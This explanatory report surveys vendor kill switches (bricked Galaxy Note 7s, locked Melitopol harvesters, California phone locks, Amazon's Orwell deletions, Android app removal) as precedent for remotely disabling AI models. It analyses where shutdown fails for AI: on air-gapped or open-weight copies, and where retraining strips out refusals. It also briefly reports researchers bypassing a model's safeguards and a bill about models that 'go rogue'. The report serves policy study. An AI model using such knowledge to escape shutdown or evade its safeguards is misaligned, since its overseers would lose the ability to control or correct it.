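# Vendor kill switches in other technologies as precedent for remotely disabling AI

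## What a vendor kill switch is and what makes one work

A vendor kill switch is any means a supplier has of stopping a product from working after the customer has it. In computing generally, a kill switch shuts down a device or program, usually to thwart a thief or stop machinery in an emergency. TechTarget's *kill switch* gives the big red button in a factory as an example. A worker in danger can reach that button, whereas a vendor's switch is controlled by the seller, who may be on another continent. Using a vendor kill switch is remote disablement, which means making a product unusable from a distance by any method. Suppliers have done this to phones, home-automation hubs and stolen tractors.

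For AI, the practical questions are whether a developer could stop a model that other people already held, and what those people would do next. Two episodes from 2026 involving the American developer Anthropic suggest that the answer to the first question depends on whose computers hold the model. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the company disabled both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In April, however, Anthropic had told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate its model Claude once the Pentagon had installed it on classified networks, as AP reported in *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

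### Three forms of remote disablement

Suppose a company sells cafés an espresso machine with a built-in mobile connection. Once an hour, the machine contacts the company's server to report faults and download new software. That connection is a management channel, the route a supplier uses to update, monitor or control a device.

The company's most direct option is an active command, a message that tells a device to lock, delete or stop something. Here it might lock the pump. The lock takes hold when the machine next connects, which would be within the hour on a café counter but never in a cellar without a signal. A second message can release the lock if the machine can still receive messages. Some commands cannot be undone this way. In 2016 Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7, whose batteries were catching fire, and got back more than 90 per cent of the phones. *Regulation through “bricking”*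 (Tusikov, 2019) recounts that, to deal with the rest, Samsung sent out an update that stopped the American phones from charging. Those phones would soon run out of power and be unable to receive a correction.

Withdrawal of support is slower. The supplier stops providing the updates, data, parts or repairs that the product needs, and the product degrades over time. If the espresso company stops shipping seals and software, cafés can still serve coffee that day, but they will have trouble when a seal wears out or a security flaw goes unpatched. Fitbit bought the smartwatch maker Pebble in December 2016 but didn't end software support for Pebble watches until June 2018. A supplier can resume support at any time, though by then customers may have a backlog of repairs or have switched to another product.

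The third form depends on a hosted service, a product that runs on computers the supplier or its partner controls, so customers can't use it once their access ends. If the espresso machine fetches its brewing settings from the company's server for every cup, the company can stop all its machines at once by turning the server off, without sending them anything. Nest, a maker of smart-home systems, did roughly this with the Revolv hub, a box that linked lights, motion sensors and garage doors. Nest announced that the service would end on 16 May 2016, and on that date working hubs in people's homes stopped functioning. Nest also deleted the data, which made the shutdown hard to undo. Anthropic kept everything it needed to switch its models back on, and restored access on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

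### Five conditions for success

A supplier can possess one of these methods and still fail to stop anything. Whether the espresso company succeeds depends on five conditions.

1. The supplier can reach the product. A café owner who removes the machine's SIM card closes the management channel and is safe from active commands. Removing the card does nothing against withdrawal of support, because there the company only has to stop sending things.

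2. The supplier can pick out the right unit. If thieves empty a warehouse, the company needs the serial numbers of the missing machines, and it needs to know that none of them has since gone to an innocent buyer. Samsung had such a list for televisions stolen in South Africa, and Digital Trends' *Samsung's ability to brick stolen TVs should be welcomed* treats that narrow targeting as a limit on misuse. Anthropic had no equivalent in June. It had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so an order about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone.

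3. The supplier has the authority to act. This usually comes from the licence that customers accept with the software. Fitbit reserved the right to disable access to its service "at any time and without notice". It can also come from a court: in 2006 one in Texas ordered the satellite-television company EchoStar to disable video recorders that customers already owned, after a patent suit by its rival TiVo. A licence clause is not complete protection, however. The US Federal Trade Commission took no action against Nest over Revolv but warned it that disabling the hubs could have amounted to an unjustified injury to consumers.

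4. The product obeys, and bypassing the switch is costly. The lock on the espresso machine lives in its firmware, the software built into a machine that controls its hardware. If a mechanic can fit a new control board for the price of a few bags of beans, the lock will hold only against owners who don't know a mechanic. Tusikov argues that people whose devices a manufacturer bricks typically have no way to resist. That seems right for most phone owners, and less obviously right for anyone with tools and a reason to use them.

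5. The user has no ready substitute. A café with an old manual machine in the storeroom loses ten minutes.

If reach, identification, authority or obedience fails, the machine keeps running. The availability of substitutes is different because its importance depends on what the supplier wants. Samsung was trying to prevent fires, so it did not matter if a customer bought another phone. A supplier that wants to deny someone a capability has failed if that person quickly gets it elsewhere. The June shutdown was open to this objection. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of the two models, Claude Fable 5, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest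 in that result, but it named the models, so others could check.

### Four places an AI model can run

The product to be disabled in an AI shutdown is a trained model, which is made up of numbers called weights, billions of them in a large model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The weights do nothing until a computer uses them to produce outputs, a process called inference, and that computer need not have any connection to the developer. What the developer can do to shut the model down therefore depends mostly on where the weights are.

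The simplest arrangement is a hosted service, in which the model's weights stay on the developer's own servers and customers send questions and receive answers over the internet. Every form of cut-off that works on hosted services works here. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that all four have procedures for some combination of slowing a customer's access, suspending it and retiring a model. Anthropic's procedure escalates from throttling through suspension to termination. Closing a customer's account is much easier than halting a model that is itself misbehaving, because powerful systems run across many machines and there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it.

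Many customers reach a model through a cloud partner instead, a company that runs the developer's model on its own servers. It can be hard for a customer to tell which company is running the model. When AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, began selling Fable 5, it offered access both through its own Bedrock service, which keeps customers' data within AWS infrastructure, and through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operates. Three days later, about four hours after the government's letter arrived, AWS told Bedrock users in a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. For those customers, the developer's kill switch was a request to AWS, and it worked because AWS complied.

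A third group runs the model on a network with no connection to the public internet, such as a classified military system. The best evidence about this group comes from a lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk following a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role ended once it provided the model, and that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model afterwards. Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Its contract banned certain uses, but it had no technical means to enforce the ban. Most of this rests on a declaration by an Anthropic executive, but the government had a strong incentive to contradict him and offered no evidence that he was wrong.

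The only option left to the developer in that setting is a weak form of withdrawing support. An espresso machine wears out, but the court found that deployed Claude models are static and cannot degrade on their own. It also found that Anthropic cannot patch a model the way a company patches ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. A developer that falls out with such a customer can refuse to supply the replacement, but the customer keeps a model that works as well as before and slowly falls behind newer ones.

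Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can take down its own download page, but every existing copy will keep running. Ansari notes that there is nothing shared to monitor when a model runs on a consumer's machine with no network supervisor. A developer might try to build restraint into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, but a capable user can undo this by retraining the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a bill with the same limit, whose "full shutdown" covered only copies and derivatives that the developer controlled.

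### Who holds the switch

The espresso machine's lock could belong to the café owner, who might want to use it after a burglary. It could also belong to the company that sold the machine, or a government could have the power to order its use. The engineering may be identical in all three cases, but different people would fear it. The security writer Bruce Schneier noticed this early. In *Kill Switches and Remote Control*, he observed that the Pentagon wanted a kill switch on airplanes while worrying that enemies might have hidden some in its own equipment.

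The party that decides to use a kill switch may not be the one that can operate it. Analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology call whoever has technical control of a switch the "intervention owner", and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji) stresses that this may not be the technology's developer or owner. In June the US Commerce Department made the decision, and Anthropic and AWS carried it out. The department had no switch of its own, only legal authority over a company that did, and even that authority was open to argument. Rozenshtein thought the government had most likely relied on export-control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement by letter with immediate effect. He found this plausible, but doubted whether using a model remotely counts as an "export". In July two members of Congress introduced a bill to give the federal government clear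 authority, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

### Capability, use and fear

People arguing about kill switches often confuse what a supplier could do, what it has done, and what its customers fear it will do. Evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

A capability is proven if someone has demonstrated the mechanism or at least documented it. This shows that the supplier could act, but not whether it would. Documentation is weaker proof than demonstration. Ansari found that shutdown procedures are ready for use, but that finding depends on a cooperative company running the model. He rated twenty controls, including shutdown, and judged none adequate against a state that runs the model itself and does not want to comply.

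An actual use proves more, because all the parts had to work together under real conditions. It also provides the only direct evidence of how customers react. After the June shutdown, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors, and the think tank CEPA argued that the episode had hurt the people defending networks and angered Europeans. But the shutdown involved a hosted service, and the developer and a cloud partner both obeyed within hours, so it doesn't show what would happen with a copy on somebody else's isolated network.

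A buyer may sincerely fear a kill switch or use the fear as a pretext, so the stated fear does not prove that a switch exists. In March 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude in the middle of a military operation, and later that month he told the court that some such interference was reasonably likely. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's file to explain how Anthropic could do it. A week after making the claim, Michael filed a second declaration that left it out, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The judge concluded that the government's designation of Anthropic was retaliation for the company's public criticism.

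Proving that a vendor has no kill switch does not necessarily end the customer's worry. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version of the model, though the court thought many other software suppliers posed just as much risk of this. In the parallel appeal in Washington, Judge Katsas was willing to set aside the real-time kill switch. "They still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

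## Locking stolen machines: tractors from Ukraine and smartphones

Hardly anybody objects when a vendor kill switch stops a thief. Theft ought to be where remote locks work best and cause the least trouble, because the supplier and the rightful owner want the same thing. But the evidence that the locks work is patchier than their reputation suggests. The most famous case, in which Russian troops stole farm machinery in Ukraine and found they could not start it, rests mostly on one anonymous source. There is more evidence for smartphone locks, and a California law that requires them lets the phone's owner, rather than its maker, decide whether to use the switch.

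### What happened in Melitopol

Russian forces had occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, since early March 2022. On 1 May the CNN reporters Fylyppov and Lister described in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* how troops had emptied the Agrotek dealership there, which sold John Deere equipment. The troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, then took everything else over the next few weeks, 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million. Rival groups of soldiers did the looting, some coming in the morning and others in the evening.

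Some of the machines were taken only to a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, and their GPS equipment tracked them, most recently to the village of Zakhan Yurt. CNN's contact said that when the thieves got the harvesters to Chechnya, they "could not even turn them on", because someone had locked the machines remotely. By the time of the report, the harvesters seemed to be on a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. The contact also said that the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and that even selling the harvesters for spare parts would make them some money.

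Almost all of this account comes from one person, apparently a local businessman, whose name CNN withheld for safety. CNN did not explain how someone in Melitopol knew what happened when thieves tried to start the machines in Chechnya. The machines' data could have shown it, but that is a guess. The contact also spoke only of harvesters and did not say how many machines were locked. The figures of 27 machines and $5 million refer to what was stolen, though many retellings used them for what was locked.

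Other sources offer some support. The German broadcaster DW found that a Ukrainian dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had posted on Facebook about thefts of John Deere harvesters and of machinery made by the Swedish firm Väderstad. Väderstad had commented under the posts that the machines had been locked remotely. This makes Väderstad a second source, and a manufacturer, although its comment may have concerned only its own equipment. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022) includes a video of looted tractors and combines on lorries. The video is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Ukrainian caption says the machines came from the Donetsk region, and Melitopol is in Zaporizhzhia.

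It is also unclear who locked the machines remotely. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, credited the dealership. Fritts (2022), in *Kill-Switch Tractors and Techno-Pessimism*, credited John Deere, and Telishevska, in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, credited the machines' owners. All three relied on CNN, which had not named anyone. The Drive (2022) noticed this and asked Deere for details, but had received no reply when it published. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, questioned the major manufacturers and got no answer either.

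### How a command could have reached the harvesters

Deere's documents describe most of the route from a dealer's computer to the inside of a tractor. The main one is a 2016 operator's manual, *JDLink™ Modular Telematics Gateway 4G LTE, Service ADVISOR™ Remote, and Ethernet Switch*. JDLink is Deere's name for its management channel. The manual covers the general system, and the machines in Melitopol may have had different equipment.

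1. **Modem (documented).** A connected machine carries a telematics gateway, a small computer with its own firmware, a mobile modem and a SIM card.

2. **Mobile network (documented).** The gateway sends and receives data over the ordinary phone network. The contract that John Deere (2018) offered customers for this service covered both Ukraine and Russia, so crossing the border would not by itself have cut the connection.

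3. **Deere's servers (documented).** The gateway registers with a central Deere server, which stores the machine's data and passes requests back to it.

4. **Dealer's tools (documented).** A program called Service ADVISOR Remote lets a dealer's technician read fault codes and send new software without visiting the machine. Under the 2018 contract, dealers could see a machine's diagnostic data unless the customer restricted them.

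5. **Machine's controllers (documented).** These are the computers that run the machine's various systems. A dealer can reprogram most of them through the gateway.

6. **Lock (inferred).** The manual's list of JDLink functions includes maps, remote diagnosis and an alert when a machine leaves a set area or starts outside permitted hours. It does not include a command to stop the machine from starting.

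The dealership's remote programming tool, though the obvious explanation for how the harvesters were disabled, does not fit the story well, because a thief would have had to accept the software from the cab. When a dealer sends software this way, a message appears on the cab display. The operator has to press one button to download the software and another to install it, and installation can take up to 40 minutes with the engine off.

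If CNN's contact was right, a command could probably be sent without asking the person in the cab. The manual documents one way to do this, since the gateway itself accepts firmware updates from Deere with no action by the operator or the dealer. A lock could have been sent the same way, which would suggest that Deere sent it. It could also have been a separate command to an immobiliser, the device that keeps an engine from starting without the right key. Deere advertises immobilisers as standard on several tractor series sold in Britain and Ireland, according to *John Deere's digital security* in the South African magazine Farmer's Weekly. If the thieves had the wrong keys, an immobiliser could have kept a harvester from starting without any remote command, though both the contact and Väderstad described a remote lock.

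The timing of a lock command also mattered. For up to seven days after someone switches a machine off, the gateway sleeps and wakes on a schedule to call Deere's server. After that, it hibernates and cannot send or receive until someone turns the key. A command sent soon after the theft could have reached a harvester on the back of a truck, but one sent two weeks later would not have arrived until a thief turned the key somewhere with a phone signal.

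The 2018 contract treats unauthorised use of the service on a stolen device as abuse, and the remedy it gives Deere is to cut off the service. That would have ended the tracking but left the engine working, so this remedy did not stop the harvesters.

### Doctorow's objection

The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow found the story alarming, though many readers enjoyed it. In Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* (2022), he reasoned that if Deere's authorised technicians can disable any tractor in the world, so can anyone who "suborns, hacks or blackmails" one of them. Russian hackers had already attacked Ukrainian infrastructure, and they could use the mechanism that stopped a few looters to shut down farms across Ukraine.

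In a follow-up, Pluralistic's *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"*, Doctorow widened the point to anyone who can "pressure, hack, or convince" the company. Pressure needs no technical skill, and he lists the US government among those who might apply it. He also argued that Deere's locks exist mainly to control who repairs its tractors, and that catching looters was a side benefit. He granted that such locks make stolen goods a little less valuable to thieves, but he thought the danger of somebody disabling every machine at once was much more serious.

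Supporters of remote locking reply that theft is common, while a mass attack is hypothetical. DW noted that thefts of farm machinery cause large losses to farmers and insurers around the world, that insurers recommend GPS tracking, and that many manufacturers now have software to disable stolen vehicles. In *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, compared a stolen tractor to a stolen car, whose owner would want every chance of getting it back. He accepted that hackers could do serious damage by breaking into a big manufacturer, but thought they would still have to attack farm by farm, which would be a slow way to bring down a country's agriculture.

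Fulton's last point holds for some routes of attack but not others. If an attacker had to send software through the dealer's tool, every operator would have to press the buttons, and word would soon spread. An attacker who controlled Deere's central server and could use a channel that needs nobody's permission would not have to go farm by farm. The Melitopol story, if true, suggests that such a channel exists, so people who celebrate the lock have to accept a good part of Doctorow's premise. His "any tractor, anywhere" is still too strong, because Deere's satellite link, which some machines use where there is no phone signal, does not support the dealer's remote tool, and a hibernating gateway cannot receive anything. Neither man quantified the risk of a mass attack or the thefts that locks prevent, and their disagreement about whether the switch is worth having depends on both.

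### Phone locks and the California law

Apple introduced Activation Lock for iPhones in September 2013. It ties a phone to its owner's Apple account, so a thief who wipes the phone cannot set it up again without the owner's password. A year later California passed SB 962, which required a lock on every smartphone made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state.

*Section 22761* of the California Business and Professions Code (2017) requires a lock that, once triggered, can stop calls, texts, web browsing and apps for anyone the owner has not authorised. The lock must survive a factory reset, because a thief could otherwise erase it in a few minutes, and it must keep the phone from rejoining a mobile network. During setup, the phone must prompt its owner to turn the lock on. The owner can refuse or switch it off at any time, and can restore a locked phone after getting it back. Calls to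 911 must still work on a locked phone.

Sixteen companies, including Apple, Google and Samsung, had already signed a similar voluntary commitment to put a free lock on phones made for sale in the United States after the same date, 1 July 2015. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) explains why supporters of SB 962 wanted the lock on by default. A thief cannot tell which phones are locked, so a lock that only careful owners turn on protects those owners' data but barely discourages theft. If thieves believe that most stolen phones will be useless, they have less reason to steal any. The committee compared this to herd immunity, in which vaccinating most people also protects the rest.

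#### Did thefts fall?

Smartphone theft was a large problem before the law. The committee cited a Consumer Reports estimate that 3.1 million Americans had a smartphone stolen in 2013, up from 2.1 million the year before. The San Francisco district attorney, who sponsored the bill, attributed 60 per cent of robberies in the city and up to 75 per cent in Oakland to smartphone theft. *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (Djuhana, 2015) gave the same two percentages when the law came into force, so they cannot be used to measure its effect.

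The best comparison comes from police figures that New York's attorney general published in June 2014, covering the six months before and after Apple introduced its lock. iPhone robberies fell by 38 per cent in San Francisco, and iPhone thefts fell by 24 per cent in London. Thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no comparable lock at the time, rose in both cities. Techlicious quoted Senator Mark Leno, who wrote SB 962, as saying that police were seeing fewer thefts of phones that already had kill switches, though he gave no figures.

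The Samsung comparison is useful because more policing should have reduced thefts of both brands. It also suggests that some thieves switched targets, in which case total thefts fell by less than the iPhone figures imply. The months before and after the launch also fall in different seasons, which could itself affect street crime.

These causes are hard to separate. In May 2014 San Francisco's transit system reported a 77 per cent fall in smartphone thefts, which the Assembly committee attributed to extra police officers paid for by a $1 million federal grant. But by then iPhones had had Activation Lock for eight months. Both the police and the lock may have reduced thefts, even where only one was given credit.

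The effect of SB 962 itself is even harder to measure, because the voluntary commitment began on the same day as the law and covered the whole country. A fall in thefts after July 2015 could have come from either, or from Apple's earlier lock spreading as people replaced old phones. Phone locks probably deter some theft, but how much the mandate added is unknown.

#### Why people accepted it

SB 962 faced opposition. The Senate voted 19 to 17 in favour on 24 April 2014, too few votes to pass it. LegiScan's *CA SB962* (2014) records that the Senate amended the bill on 5 May and passed it 26 to 8 three days later. The governor signed it in August. According to the district attorney's office, as quoted by the Consumer Federation of California, companies that made 97 per cent of the smartphones sold in the United States had dropped their opposition by the Assembly vote, though the wireless industry's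 trade group, CTIA, had not.

Much of the argument over SB 962 was about liability. According to NDTV, legislators of both parties objected that shops could be fined $500 to $2,500 per phone for a fault in somebody else's product. Another senator worried about a side effect, that owners were using tracking software to find thieves and confront them. Doctorow had a different complaint about tractors, that a stranger could use the lock against the machine's owner, and SB 962 left less room for that.

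The owner decides whether the lock is on and can undo it. The committee's reason for the opt-out was that some people would not want the location tracking that comes with certain locks. Under the law, any government request to interrupt service through the lock must also comply with a separate statute. Deere's 2016 manual gave farmers a less attractive choice. They could remove Deere's access to the machine's data, but they then lost the ability to view that data and use remote service.

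Owner control is probably not the whole explanation, since phone theft affected millions of voters and manufacturers were already building the locks. The law also left manufacturers with more power than the phrase "owner's control" suggests. It governs who may switch off the anti-theft lock, but it does not stop a manufacturer from disabling phones in some other way. Samsung did this in December 2016 with an update to the recalled Galaxy Note 7s, and nothing in the law gave owners a right to refuse it.

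### The five conditions in each case

Phones and tractors differ most in how reliably the vendor can reach them after a theft. A stolen phone is worth little unless it can join a network, and joining a network exposes it to the lock. A harvester can cut wheat without a connection, so a thief who disables the modem before a command arrives can still use the machine. Vendors can also lose contact with machines that nobody has tampered with. IPSO's *Goodbye 2G/3G, hello 4G*, a notice to Deere customers in Europe, warned that older JDLink modems would lose service from 31 January 2026 as phone companies shut down the networks those modems use.

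The stolen machines in Melitopol were easy to identify because the thieves had taken the dealership's whole stock, so there was little danger of locking an innocent farmer's tractor by mistake. Phone owners link their phones to an account before any theft, so nobody has to draw up a list of stolen phones afterwards. The person most likely to be locked out by mistake is someone who buys a used phone in good faith and finds that it is still linked to another person's account.

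In both cases, there was little serious doubt about who had the authority to lock the machines. If the tractors in Melitopol were unsold stock, the dealership was locking its own property or asking Deere to do so. Under SB 962, a phone's owner has that authority.

Whether the harvesters stayed locked is the most important question in the Melitopol story, and the one with the least evidence. The thieves had physical possession of the machines, had apparently hired help, and had no deadline except the farming season. Doctorow predicted that if they broke the lock, they would probably do it with modified Deere software from Ukraine, which farmers elsewhere already used to get around repair restrictions. CNN published its report while the thieves were still trying, so it shows only that the lock delayed them. California's lawmakers expected similar attempts on phones. They required the lock to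 survive a reset, and they made sellers liable for knowingly selling phones with a flaw in the lock that the manufacturer had told them it could not fix.

A thief who needs a working combine to harvest a field can steal or buy another, but one who only wants money may be able to sell the locked machine for parts. The combines in Melitopol cost $300,000 each, and CNN's contact expected even the locked ones to bring in some money that way. For phones, SB 962 aimed to cut the resale price enough that stealing them was no longer worthwhile, which can work even if some thieves still sell the screens.

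## Removing books and apps from customers' devices

In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted e-books from customers' e-readers because the seller had no right to sell them. Nobody sympathised with the people holding the Melitopol harvesters, who had stolen them, but Amazon's customers had paid for the books in good faith and thought they owned them. Amazon was sued, and its chief executive apologised. Less than two years later Google began deleting malicious apps that about 260,000 people had downloaded. The reaction was much milder, although that was more than a hundred times the number of e-readers Amazon had affected.

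### The Orwell deletion

A small publisher called MobileReference sold editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* for Amazon's Kindle e-reader. Orwell died in 1950, so his work was out of copyright in Canada and Australia, but not in the United States. An Amazon spokesman said a third party without the rights had added the books through the company's self-service platform (Italie, *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*, 2009). When the rights holder complained, Amazon stopped selling the books, erased them from customers' devices and refunded the price. It deleted them from fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to settlement papers cited in AFP's *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009).

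Amazon did not clearly explain the removals to its customers. Antoine Bruguier, a Californian who had paid $3.20 for *1984*, later set out his emails with Amazon in a legal complaint, *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2009). On the afternoon of 16 July, Amazon confirmed a refund he had not asked for. Late that evening, it told him that there was a "problem" with the book and that his Kindle would remove it. He replied that he liked the book and wanted to keep it, and customer service answered that it could offer no further insight. Amazon did not tell him until about 31 hours after the first email that it had never had the right to sell the book. *Unauthorized Orwell Works Pulled From Kindle* (Versteegh, 2009) reported that Amazon told other customers the publisher had pulled the titles.

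Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old in Michigan, had bought *1984* for 99 cents because his school assigned it over the summer. On 20 July, after reading about the deletions online, he switched on his Kindle. It opened at the last page he had read, and moments later the book disappeared. His notes survived in a separate file, but a note such as "remember this paragraph for your thesis" is worthless without the paragraph. He was less than halfway through the book, and he described the notes as brainstorming and "nothing super concrete" in an interview quoted in Kellogg's *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell*.

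Amazon backed down quickly. By 19 July its spokesman had promised that the company would not remove books "in these circumstances" again (CBC News, 2009). On 23 July Jeff Bezos, the chief executive, called Amazon's solution "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". In September, about two months after the deletion, Amazon offered to reverse it by giving affected customers a free new copy with their annotations restored (Helft, 2009, *Amazon.com Offers to Replace Copies of Orwell Book*). Customers who did not want the book could have $30 instead.

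### How Amazon reached a purchased file

Every Kindle had a built-in mobile connection, which Amazon called Whispernet, so that a customer could buy a book almost anywhere and start reading within about a minute. Amazon's servers kept a record of each account's purchases, and the Kindle synchronised with those servers over Whispernet. Amazon could also use the connection to remove books from the device.

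Amazon told Bruguier by email that the Kindle would remove *1984* automatically "upon the activation of the wireless". The plaintiffs described this as an active command to delete. The Kindle may instead have routinely checked its contents against the account and deleted a title that was no longer listed. Either way, the device had to connect before the book could be removed, which is probably why Gawronski's copy lasted until he switched his Kindle on. A customer who left the wireless off could presumably have finished the book, but could not have bought another over the air.

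Amazon easily met most of the five conditions for a working kill switch. It could reach the devices, it knew exactly which accounts had bought the books, and the Kindles carried out its commands. It was much less clear that Amazon had the authority to remove the books.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Gawronski and Bruguier sued in federal court in Seattle on 30 July, hoping to represent all Kindle owners. They made six legal claims. The simplest was that Amazon had violated its own terms of use, which gave a buyer "the non-exclusive right to keep a permanent copy" of a book. They asked the court to declare this, and separately claimed breach of contract. They also claimed that Amazon had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by damaging their devices with an unauthorised command. Two older kinds of claim treated the e-books like physical belongings: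 trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, and conversion, which means taking it. The sixth claim, under Washington State's consumer protection law, was that Amazon had misled buyers about what they were getting.

Amazon had already refunded the price, so the plaintiffs needed to show some other loss. They cited the cost of replacing the book: by the end of July the Kindle edition of *1984* cost $9.99, about ten times what Gawronski had paid. They also argued that a Kindle, new or second-hand, was worth less if Amazon could delete things from it, and that Gawronski would have to redo his notes.

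A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy described the contract claim as strong, though the damages might be modest, and the other claims as at least plausible. In Amazon's favour, MTLR's *Gawronski v. Amazon* summarises the view that the sales infringed copyright, and that if technology now allows a seller to take back an infringing copy, people should perhaps get used to it. Infringement is a good reason to stop selling a book but a weaker one for deleting copies from devices that customers own, especially when Amazon had promised the opposite in its terms.

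No court decided who was right, because the parties filed a settlement on 25 September. Amazon agreed to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $150,000, and the lead firm said it would give its share to charity. Amazon also promised not to remotely delete or modify works on devices bought and used in the United States. The text quoted in TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* has four exceptions:

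1. The user consents.
2. The user asks for a refund or fails to pay, for instance because a card company declines the charge.
3. A court or regulator orders the deletion or change.
4. The deletion or change is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, or to protect the operation of a device or its network. The example given is removing harmful code.

Under the second exception in the settlement, a refund permits a deletion only if the customer requested it, and nobody had requested the refunds Amazon issued in 2009. The third exception is more worrying for readers, because if Orwell's rights holder had obtained a court order, Amazon could have deleted the same books again without breaking its promise.

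Some critics had wanted Amazon to give up remote deletion entirely. The plaintiffs quoted the Slate writer Farhad Manjoo, who thought the company should remove the feature so that no government could compel a mass deletion. The digital-rights group EFF also asked Amazon to disable it permanently and to let customers back up their annotated books on their own computers. Amazon kept the feature but accepted limits on its use.

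### Whether Amazon kept its promise

Amazon seems to have kept the promise as far as deletion goes. No similar mass removal from American Kindles has come to light since 2009. Smaller deletions could have gone unreported, though, because a customer who loses one book may complain only to customer service.

The promise also covers modifying books. In early 2023 the British publisher Puffin issued revised editions of Roald Dahl's children's books, and the new text replaced the old on Kindles that already had the earlier editions. If that happened on an American Kindle without the owner's consent, it would be hard to reconcile with the settlement. But Puffin's editions were British, and the promise does not protect Kindles outside the United States.

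On 26 February 2025 Amazon ended "Download & Transfer via USB", which let customers save a purchased book to a computer and move it to a Kindle by cable. The change made customers more dependent on the management channel, though it deleted nothing and the settlement did not forbid it. Previously, customers could keep a Kindle offline for years and still add purchased books to it, or keep a spare file on a hard drive (some also stripped the copy protection). Now a Kindle has to connect to receive a new purchase, and Amazon can access it remotely while it is connected. The discontinued option was the nearest thing customers had to the better personal backups that EFF asked for in 2009.

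### Google's removal message

The terms of Google's Android app store mentioned that Google could delete apps from customers' phones, and the press had noticed by October 2008, according to FOSS Force, a site about open-source software. Google first used this power in June 2010, against the security researcher Jon Oberheide.

Oberheide had published an app disguised as a preview of the new *Twilight* film. It showed a picture from the film while quietly checking a server for new code to run. He wanted to show that an attacker could get many people to install a harmless-looking app, wait for someone to discover a flaw in Android, and then take over every phone with the app before the phone companies sent out a fix. The app was downloaded about 200 times in its first day, but downloads slowed as bad reviews came in. After Forbes covered his work, Google asked him to withdraw his two apps from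 the store, and he did. Later that day, he received a notification on his own phone that Google had removed them.

*Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (Oberheide, 2010) explains the mechanism. An Android phone of that time kept a permanent connection open to Google's servers and re-established it whenever the phone changed networks. When a customer pressed "Install" in the store, Google's server sent an install message over this connection, and the phone then installed the app. To delete an app, the server sent a removal message the same way. As with the Kindle, deliveries and deletions used the same connection, so a customer could not easily block deletions without also blocking deliveries.

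Google's explanation for using the feature was a little odd. In *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* (Cannings, 2010), the head of Android security wrote that the company had built it for malicious apps that pose a threat, but that these two apps were not designed for malicious use and could not read private data. Most users had already uninstalled them because they were "practically useless". Google invoked its terms of service to remove the remaining copies and "complete the cleanup". FOSS Force complained that there seemed to be no reason for the removal. Oberheide himself did not mind, and thought the security benefits were worth having. He was more concerned that an attacker might be able to forge the install message.

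Google had a much better reason to remove apps from customers' devices in March 2011. Somebody had uploaded more than 50 apps carrying malware known as DroidDream, some of them pirated copies of legitimate apps. When a user opened one, it exploited flaws in older versions of Android to escape the restrictions that normally confine apps. It then installed a second app that the user could not see or remove without special permission. According to a Google spokesman in LinuxInsider's *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better*, 260,000 people had downloaded the apps, though not all of them would have opened one. An early report, Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps (update)* (2011), had given lower figures of 21 apps and 50,000 downloads.

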